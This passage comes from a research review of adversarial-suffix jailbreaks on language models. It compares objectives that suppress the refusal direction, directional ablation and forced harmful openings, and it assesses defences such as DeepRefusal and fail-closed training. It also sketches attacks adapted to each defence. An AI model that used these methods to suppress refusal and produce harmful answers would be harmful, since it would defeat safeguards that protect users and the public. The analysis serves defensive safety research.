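On the simplest version of the steepness view, a high NLL makes a target a better guide, so an attacker should prefer less likely openings. *AdvPrefix* does well by choosing more likely ones, which fits better with the idea that a high NLL mainly means the search has further to go. The result also fits the view that the first words matter because of how the model continues them. Since the method selects openings for both their likelihood and their continuations, the overall gain does not show which matters more.

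*Guiding Not Forcing* (ACL 2025) argues that GCG's target imposes two constraints that a harmful answer doesn't need. The target requires the answer to follow a fixed pattern, and it penalises the model for not matching the target's last tokens. Removing both constraints raised the average success rate of Llama-3 suffixes on other models from 18.4% to 50.3%.

There is also more direct evidence that the standard loss is an imperfect guide. Zhou and colleagues examined 50 candidate suffixes from the last step of a GCG search, and the one with the lowest loss did not have the highest success rate. Huang and colleagues tried each suffix on all 50 requests and found that, on average, the suffixes worked better across the whole set than on the requests used to optimise them.

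The best single suffix did better still, succeeding on 88% of all 50 requests on Llama-2, where suffixes succeeded on their own requests 34% of the time. On Llama-3, the rates were 18% and 2%. Part of this gap is luck, because the best of the 50 suffixes was picked using the same requests that measure its success. Huang and colleagues confirmed that results varied a lot between random seeds, but luck can't explain why suffixes on average also did better on the whole set than on their own requests.

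They suspect that the successful suffixes switch off refusal in general instead of making the model produce one particular text, which led them to add the activation objective. Another explanation they offer, which could also be true, is that the loss for a request's own target is hard to optimise, so the search gets stuck in poor solutions.

### Objectives with no target text

If successful suffixes work by switching off refusal, an attacker might not need a harmful target at all. Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, tested this on Llama-2 7B. They kept GCG's search but replaced the target text with the projection on Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction, in five versions:

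- **Single** brings the projection to zero at one layer and one token.
- **Negative** uses the same layer and token but pushes the projection below zero.
- **Layer** covers every token at that layer.
- **Token** covers that token at every layer.
- **All** covers every token at every layer.

They optimised one suffix for each version over 200 steps and tested it on harmful requests that the search had not used.

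| Method | Phrase matching | Llama Guard | HarmBench classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| GCG with a harmful target | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Single | 84% | 6% | 4% |
| Negative | 81% | 3% | 3% |
| Layer | 81% | 3% | 1% |
| Token | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| All | 91% | 9% | 1% |
| Directional ablation | 98% | 54% | 62% |

Suppressing refusal everywhere works almost as well as ablation when success is measured by phrase matching, but under the HarmBench classifier it succeeds 1% of the time, compared with 62% for ablation. Phrase matching also counts 39% of plain requests with no suffix as successes, although neither classifier labelled any of the answers to them harmful. The suffixes removed many stock refusal phrases from the answers but rarely produced anything harmful, much like the step away from refusal in the three-outcome example.

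In the same paper, Cakar and colleagues saw an extreme case of this with a faster version of GCG that uses a harmful target. It scored 100% by phrase matching on the smallest Gemma 3 model, but the model had become incoherent.

Ablation probably does better partly because it keeps removing the refusal direction while the model writes its answer, whereas these objectives measure the projection only on the prompt. A suffix might lower the projection there without keeping it low during the answer. Ablation also removes the projection completely, while a suffix can only lower it as far as real tokens allow.

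The experiment doesn't show that activation objectives beat harmful targets either. GCG's 0% is unusually low for this model, since other researchers have measured between 4% and 58% for GCG on it, using judges stricter than phrase matching. The comparison may therefore mostly reflect how far each search gets in 200 steps.

Cakar and colleagues also suggest that refusal is distributed over the whole forward pass, because the "all" version did best by phrase matching. Another abstract, *Accelerating Adversarial Suffix Optimization via Continuous Relaxation and Activation-Guided Objectives*, describes the same methods in almost the same words. But it reports that targeting a single layer and position works better than suppressing refusal globally, and concludes that refusal is localised.

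Both conclusions are uncertain. In the later results, "all" scores higher than "single" on phrase matching and Llama Guard but lower on HarmBench, and the Llama Guard and HarmBench rates are so low that a few answers could reverse the order. Cakar and colleagues acknowledge that a wider objective might do better simply because it gives the search a richer gradient.

Location is also hard to infer from these objectives. A suffix can't change the activations at the request's tokens, so those tokens only add a constant to the loss in the "layer" and "all" versions. The search can lower the projection at the template tokens, where it plausibly affects refusal, but it can also lower it at the suffix's own tokens, which might improve the loss without making a refusal less likely.

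### Matching the activations of a steered model

Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich, aimed for a complete set of activations instead of a low projection. Akar first subtracted the refusal direction at the template tokens in four layers and recorded the activations that resulted. The search then looked for a suffix that would produce the same activations without the intervention:

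loss = Σ ‖activation with the suffix − target activation‖²

A suffix can lower the projection while also moving the activation far in other directions, some of which might make the answers useless. Matching the whole activation discourages this, which is its advantage over using the projection alone.

Akar compared this objective with a harmful target on 22 requests, one from each category in the test set. Both searches optimised a separate suffix for each request over the same number of steps.

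| Model and judge | GCG with a harmful target | Matching the target activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, HarmBench | 13.6% | 27.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B, phrase matching | 36.4% | 90.9% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, HarmBench | 50.0% | 40.9% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, phrase matching | 100% | 90.9% |

The activation objective succeeded on three more requests than the other objective on Gemma and two fewer on Qwen, according to the HarmBench classifier, so neither objective is clearly better. Phrase matching suggests a much larger advantage on Gemma.

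Imperfect search only partly explains the modest results. When Akar subtracted the refusal direction from Gemma's activations at the template tokens, without any suffix, the HarmBench rate was only 50.0%. A suffix that reproduced the target activations perfectly would therefore succeed about half the time. The suffixes avoided refusal phrases more often than the direct intervention did, with phrase-matching rates of 90.9% and 81.8% respectively, but they produced fewer harmful answers.

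For comparison, Akar used the same method to make models answer ordinary English questions in German. The direct intervention made Gemma answer in German 90.0% of the time and the suffixes did so 86.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% for GCG with a German target phrase. A suffix can therefore reproduce almost all of an intervention's effect when the intervention reliably causes the behaviour.

The searches for German and for refusal also reduced their losses by similar amounts. Akar suggests that the refusal direction may have more to do with avoiding stock phrases than with producing harmful answers. Ablating the direction throughout an answer does produce harmful content, which is evidence against a strong version of this claim. A more cautious interpretation is that changing the activations just before the answer often isn't enough to keep a harmful answer going.

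The thesis also tested an earlier method that pushes the angle between the activation and the refusal direction towards a chosen value. On Gemma, with the original choice of token, the method's success rate was 100% by phrase matching but 4.5% (one request out of 22) by HarmBench. Using all the template tokens raised the HarmBench rate to 22.7%. Akar could not reproduce the success rates originally reported and attributes the difference to the choice of judge.

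As in Huang and colleagues' tests, a shared suffix could do better than separate ones. On Gemma, scored with HarmBench, a single suffix optimised on all 22 requests succeeded on 45.5% of them, compared with 27.3% for separate suffixes. The shared suffix also succeeded on 31.8% of 22 new requests, but it failed completely on the larger Gemma 2 9B. IRIS suffixes often transferred well between models, possibly because of the harmful target in IRIS, but the models and judges differ too much to be sure.

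The activation objective can work without a harmful target. Wollschläger and colleagues' suffixes, which targeted only a refusal direction, reached a 36% success rate. But no result so far shows that such an objective reliably produces more harmful answers than a well-optimised harmful target.

### What each study compares

The studies compare different things, so they disagree less than it appears from their headline numbers. In the table, "towards harm" means the objective makes a harmful answer more likely, and "away from refusal" means it makes refusal text less likely or weakens the refusal signal. The results in the last column come from each study's judge of harmful content, not from phrase matching.

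| Study | What the tested objective does | What it is compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Uses harmful text, direction unclear | Refusal text, direction unclear | Harmful text does better on all four models |
| Zhou and colleagues | Towards harm and away from refusal | Towards harm | The combination does better in all 15 comparisons |
| Huang and colleagues | Towards harm and away from refusal | Towards harm | 58% against 2% on Llama-3 |
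| *AdvPrefix* | Towards harm, with a chosen opening | Towards harm, with the standard opening | 80% against 14% on Llama-3 |
| *Guiding Not Forcing* | Towards harm, with fewer constraints | Towards harm, with the standard constraints | 50.3% against 18.4% when moved to other models |
| Cakar and colleagues | Away from refusal | Towards harm | 0–4% against 0% |
| Akar | Away from refusal | Towards harm | Better on one model, worse on the other |

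None of these token searches tests the most obvious alternative to GCG's loss, one that only makes refusal text less likely. A fair test would run the same search for the same number of steps with three losses: one that makes a compliant opening more likely, one that makes a refusal less likely, and one that does both. It would report useless and harmful answers separately, because the three-outcome example implies that the second loss will produce many useless answers but few harmful ones. Running it on base models as well would show how much of any difference comes from safety training.

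## Whether training that changes the representation stops suffixes

Most evidence for the three explanations comes from models that were not trained to resist suffixes. Defences provide a different kind of test. If some structure in a model causes the weakness, training that changes the structure should make suffixes fail. If the cause is steepness, flattening the loss around harmful answers should help. If suffixes work by suppressing refusal, teaching a model to refuse without its usual refusal signal should help. If the first words decide the outcome, teaching a model to recover from a compliant opening should help.

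Any safety fine-tuning trains a model on more examples of refusal, so a fair comparison needs a second model trained on the same data without the intervention on its representations. A defence may also work simply by making the model refuse more requests of all kinds, including harmless ones.

Several kinds of training reduce GCG's success rate from tens of percent to a few percent. But some of the resulting models are still easy to break by ablating a refusal direction or forcing the response to begin harmfully, so the results don't show that a single structure is the cause.

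### Training on perturbed activations

Gu and colleagues propose layer-wise adversarial patch training. They collected 4,862 cases from eight models in which random noise at one layer had turned a safe answer into an unsafe one, and used 60% of them for training. For each case, they added noise at the layer where the model had failed and trained the model to give its original safe answer. After 20 training steps, they mixed the new weights with the original ones, choosing a mixture that kept accuracy on a test of everyday reasoning within 5 points of its starting value.

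The table shows results for the three chat models. The success rates are for noise, averaged over the most vulnerable layer and its neighbours. GSM8K is a test of school mathematics.

| Model | Noise succeeds, before | Noise succeeds, after | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57% | 22% | 76% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29% | 9% | 91% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35% | 28% | 82% | 79% |

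Unsurprisingly, training on noise protects against the same kind of noise, but on Llama 3.1 even this effect was small. The trained models are compared with the untrained ones, so extra practice at refusing could explain part of the improvement. The main experiments also don't include a suffix search on the trained models or test whether the gradient of harmful text became smaller. They are therefore weak evidence about why suffixes work.

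Latent adversarial training, an older method, is a better test of the steepness view. It searches for a change to the activations that would produce a harmful answer, then trains the model to resist it. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) used it as a baseline on five models. GCG succeeded on 17.5% to 59.5% of requests before the training and on 0% to 4.5% afterwards. The steepness view predicts this drop, but the training might have made compliance further away instead of making the slope gentler, and success rates can't show which happened.

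### Restoring and removing the refusal direction

Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, began with a direct test of refusal suppression. They took prompts from four attacks, including GCG, that had succeeded on Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B or Gemma 7B. They then reset the activation's component along the refusal direction to m, its average for the original harmful requests without the attack:

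x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂ + m

They report that this effectively disabled all four attacks without making the text worse. This is stronger evidence that the drop in the refusal signal caused the compliance than measuring the drop alone, because the intervention reverses the drop and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. It still isn't proof, because restoring the signal might override a jailbreak that worked in some other way.

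Their defence fine-tunes a model to refuse harmful requests with the refusal direction removed from its activations. They remove the direction only on a random share of the harmful examples, and train the model to answer the harmless ones as usual. Because the direction shifts as the weights change, they recompute it every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests.

The table compares this with plain refusal training on the same data. Each figure is the average verdict of three judge models on 400 requests.

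| Model and attack | No extra training | Plain refusal training | Training without the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, GCG | 27.1% | 28.3% | 13.3% |
| Mistral 7B, GCG | 63.5% | 57.5% | 16.6% |
| Gemma 7B, GCG | 61.4% | 54.7% | 11.6% |
| Llama-3 8B, ablation | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% |
| Mistral 7B, ablation | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% |
| Gemma 7B, ablation | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% |

Plain refusal training barely reduced GCG's success, so additional safety data can't explain the improvement. A general increase in refusals can't explain it either, because the share of requests that the models answered on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound harmful, fell by at most 4 points. Accuracy on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, fell by at most 0.7 points.

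These results support the refusal-suppression view, but another defence in the same comparison makes them less decisive. Continuous adversarial training disturbs the embeddings of the prompt's tokens without reference to the refusal direction. GCG succeeded 11.8% to 19.9% of the time on models trained this way, about as often as on Yu and colleagues' models, but ablating the refusal direction succeeded 36.5% to 67.2% of the time. A model can therefore resist suffixes even if it often fails to refuse once the direction is removed. Refusal suppression could still explain this if the training makes the refusal signal harder for a prompt to lower, which is plausible.

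Under ablation, the trained Llama-3 sometimes still opened with a playful remark about the request but then declined it, so a friendly opening did not commit it to a harmful answer. When GCG succeeded on this model, the suffix often led it to answer in Italian or in slang. Yu and colleagues had computed the refusal direction from ordinary English instructions, and they suspect that this is why these attacks succeeded.

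They also argue that removing the direction approximates the worst disturbance an attacker could make, which would connect their method to the steepness view. The evidence for this is thin. They compared the refusal direction with only 99 random ones, using the score

log p(refusal) / log p(compliance)

The paper treats a low score as unsafe. But both logarithms are negative, so the score as printed falls when a refusal becomes more likely. Read literally, the test results mean that adding the refusal direction strengthens refusal more than adding a random direction does.

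### Random ablation and harmful openings

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeepRefusal, which combines two kinds of training. The first also removes the refusal direction, but at random places. It selects layers at random, then tokens at random within each selected layer. With the recommended probability of 0.5 at each step, it removes the direction from about a quarter of the activations. The second is the kind of recovery training that Qi and colleagues used against shallow alignment, in which 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer are followed by a refusal.

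Xie and colleagues tested the components separately on Llama-3 8B, so theirs is the most useful defence experiment for comparing the explanations. The table shows how often three attacks succeeded.

| Training | GCG | Ablation | Forced harmful opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 92.5% | 86.8% |
| Refusals only | 62.0% | 83.5% | 82.7% |
| Refusals and recovery examples | 50.0% | 77.7% | 3.0% |
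| Refusals and random ablation | 50.0% | 0.0% | 83.7% |
| All three (DeepRefusal) | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| DeepRefusal, direction recomputed during training | 14.0% | 75.8% | 76.2% |
| Latent adversarial training | 2.0% | 91.0% | 0.0% |

Random ablation and the recovery examples each almost completely fixed the weakness they targeted, but GCG still succeeded half the time against either one alone. If suffixes worked only by suppressing this refusal direction, or only by producing a compliant opening, the training aimed at that route should have been enough to stop them. Only the combination worked, which suggests that a suffix can succeed by either route and that the training has to block both.

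The last two rows don't fit this so neatly. After latent adversarial training, GCG almost always failed even though ablation nearly always worked. In the version with a recomputed direction, GCG succeeded only 14% of the time although both other weaknesses remained. Ablation and forced openings may simply be too blunt to predict how a model responds to a suffix, since a suffix has to produce its effect through the prompt. (Xie and colleagues ran GCG on at most 100 requests, so the gap between 50% and 62% is uncertain, but the drop to 2% is far too large to be chance.)

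How much each ingredient matters also varies by model. Without any ablation, recovery examples reduced GCG's success rate to 2% on Gemma 7B but left it at 40% on Mistral 7B. With DeepRefusal, the rate was 0% on Gemma and 8% on Mistral.

General caution doesn't explain why GCG succeeded less often, because the model trained only on refusals declined 39.5% of harmless but alarming requests and was still the easiest to attack with GCG. Refusals of these requests did increase with the ablation probability, however. With the recovery examples included, raising that probability from 0 to 0.5 lowered GCG's success on Llama-3 from 50% to 2%, while refusals of the harmless requests rose from 20.0% to 28.5%. At a probability of 1, the model refused 49.5% of them. DeepRefusal also made Llama-3 somewhat worse in ordinary use, lowering its score on MT-Bench, a ten-point rating of conversation, from 6.89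 to 5.94. Refusal training alone accounted for about two thirds of that drop.

Coalson and Hong later tested DeepRefusal on five models and found that GCG succeeded between 1.5% and 11.0% of the time, which broadly confirms the original result. Ablation succeeded more often than in the original paper. On Llama-3 8B, its success rate was 16.0% with the difference-in-means direction and 37.5% with a direction found by gradient search. DeepRefusal also made Gemma 2 2B much less useful on XSTest, where the share of requests it answered fell from 98% to 34%.

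They left Yu and colleagues' method out of the comparison because it has no official code and they could not reliably reproduce its results. The recomputed version in the table, which follows the same approach, remained very vulnerable to ablation (75.8%, compared with the 10.4% that Yu and colleagues reported). The setups differ, but the original figures look less reliable than DeepRefusal's.

### Fail-closed alignment

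A lock that stays shut when the power fails is fail-closed. Coalson and Hong argue that refusal in current chat models is fail-open, because losing one direction can disable it even when the model has others. They try to train models that have several directions, each able to cause a refusal without the rest. Their method works in rounds:

1. Find a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing, using Wollschläger and colleagues' gradient search.
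2. Add it to the list of directions from earlier rounds.
3. Remove every direction on the list from the activations for harmful requests, at all layers and tokens, and train the model to refuse anyway.
4. On harmless requests, leave the activations alone and train the model to stay close to its original answers.
5. Return to the first step, for ten rounds in all.

Removing several directions takes some care if they are not perpendicular. Suppose the activation is (3, 4, 2) and the directions are (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0). Ablating the first gives (0, 4, 2). Ablating the second then gives (−1.92, 1.44, 2), which has a component along the first direction again. Coalson and Hong instead remove the whole plane that the directions span, which leaves (0, 0, 2). With Q as a matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the directions, the operation is

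x′ = x − QQᵀx

They ran GCG directly against each trained model and judged the answers with the HarmBench classifier.

| Model | No extra training | Recovery examples | Latent adversarial training | Fail-closed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 58.0% | 3.5% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3 8B | 17.5% | 8.5% | 4.5% | 1.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 59.5% | 8.0% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 40.0% | 23.5% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
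| Qwen2.5 14B | 46.0% | 43.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% |

Fail-closed training and latent adversarial training both nearly eliminated GCG's success, although only fail-closed training is designed to create separate refusal directions. Over six attacks, the average success rate was 1.6% with fail-closed training and 2.1% with latent adversarial training, a difference that was not statistically significant. The fail-closed models answered more harmless requests, 88.5% compared with 77.6%, but the training reduced Llama-2's compliance on XSTest from 72% to 46%.

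To check whether the new directions mattered, Coalson and Hong trained another version of the model, removing only the latest direction in each round. On Llama-3, ablating all ten of this version's directions produced harmful answers to 97% of requests, compared with only 1% when all ten were ablated in the fail-closed model. This is good evidence that the training changed how the model refuses. However, if the model still refuses without any of the ten, something else must be causing the refusals. Coalson and Hong suggest that it may be a nonlinear mechanism that their search can't find.

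The separate directions also seem to contribute less to robustness than one might expect. On Gemma 2 2B, the average success rate of four attacks was 54.8% without training, about 8% with a version that removed only one direction at a time, and about 1.7% with the full method. Most of the improvement therefore came without removing the earlier directions, though the comparison doesn't show how much came from ten rounds of refusal training alone.

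Coalson and Hong then measured how far attacks suppressed the directions in the trained Llama-3. Only the first five were noticeably active on harmful requests. GCG reduced the activation of each by 10% to 15%. AutoDAN and PAIR, which produce readable prompts, reduced the first two by 53% to 58% and the other three by 25% to 45%. Coalson and Hong conclude that some directions always remain active enough to cause a refusal.

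That interpretation fits AutoDAN and PAIR better than GCG. The GCG suffixes had a small effect on every direction, as if the training had made the whole signal harder for a suffix to lower. If redundancy had defeated them, one would expect them to have suppressed some directions strongly and had little effect on others. GCG succeeded on only 1% of requests to this model, so these measurements come mostly from failed attacks and don't show how far a successful suffix would have to suppress the directions.

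Forced openings complicate the first-words view. When Coalson and Hong forced the trained Llama-3 to begin with 5 to 25 tokens of compliance, it went on to give harmful answers between 83.5% and 87.5% of the time. A model can thus be almost immune to GCG and still rarely recover from a compliant opening, so refusal need not extend deep into an answer to stop GCG. The view could still be right, because the training may have stopped suffixes from producing the compliant opening. The other models did better, and forced openings succeeded at most 5.5% of the time on three of the five.

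### Coupling harmfulness and refusal

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains the harmfulness and refusal directions to become active together, to try to stop models from answering requests that they represent as harmful. It measures the two directions at the same tokens as Zhao and colleagues did, and computes a second pair from the first 32 tokens of the answer, since a model may recognise harm only once it has begun writing.

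Write a for the cosine similarity between the activation and the harmfulness direction, b for the same with the refusal direction, and k for a chosen minimum. For a harmful request, the main loss is

max(0, k − a) + max(0, k − b)

If k is 0.5, a is 0.6 and b is 0.1, the first term is zero and the second is 0.4, so training raises the refusal signal. For harmless requests, the loss penalises any positive value of a or b. Other terms train the model to write refusals and to keep its answers to harmless requests close to the originals.

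This loss adds its two parts, so training would push b upwards just as hard if a were zero, despite the name "coupling". The two directions did become more similar in the layers that Chua and colleagues trained, so a link may have formed anyway.

The evaluation used four attacks that rewrite or disguise a request, including PAIR and CodeAttack, which hides the request in a programming task. GPT-4o judged the answers. The control was trained on the same data but with only the ordinary text loss.

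| Model | Training | Average attack success | CodeAttack success | XSTest requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 43.0% | 35.0% | 10.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Same data, text loss only | 15.7% | 45.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HARC | 9.2% | 29.0% | 3.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 63.2% | 41.7% | 9.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Same data, text loss only | 25.7% | 50.5% | 33.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | HARC | 13.3% | 34.0% | 2.6% |

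HARC reduced attack success without making the models refuse more of the harmless XSTest requests, and their average scores on five tests of ability hardly changed. However, the ordinary text loss produced most of the reduction in attack success. The control lacked both the coupling and the term that keeps harmless answers close to the originals, so this term, rather than the coupling, may explain why the HARC-trained models refused so few harmless requests. CodeAttack remained difficult to stop because its prompts activated neither direction much, which left the training little to amplify.

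None of the four attacks uses an optimised suffix, so HARC can't show whether coupling the directions would stop one. In its analysis of successful jailbreaks on Llama 3.1, prompts that gave the model a persona lowered the refusal signal but left harmfulness active. PAIR prompts lowered the harmfulness signal but left refusal active, and the model still complied. A weak refusal signal just before the answer therefore does not seem to be necessary, at least for PAIR. Fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples undid the defence, but that requires access to the weights and is a different threat from a suffix.

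### Attacks adapted to the defence

Running GCG again on the trained model is a fairer test than reusing old suffixes, but GCG still optimises only for a compliant opening. An attacker who knew about fail-closed training could add the refusal directions to the loss, much as Huang and colleagues did with a single direction. Chua and colleagues also did not test attacks designed around HARC.

A low success rate at GCG's default settings may not hold against an attacker who searches for longer. In the Purple Problem experiments, longer suffixes and more search steps defeated models that had resisted every earlier suffix. Coalson and Hong found that more attempts helped modestly with a simpler attack, which keeps trying random changes to the spelling and capitalisation of a request. Its success rate on their trained Llama-2 rose from 8.4% after 1,200 attempts to 14.0% after 7,200, compared with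 98.0% on the original model.
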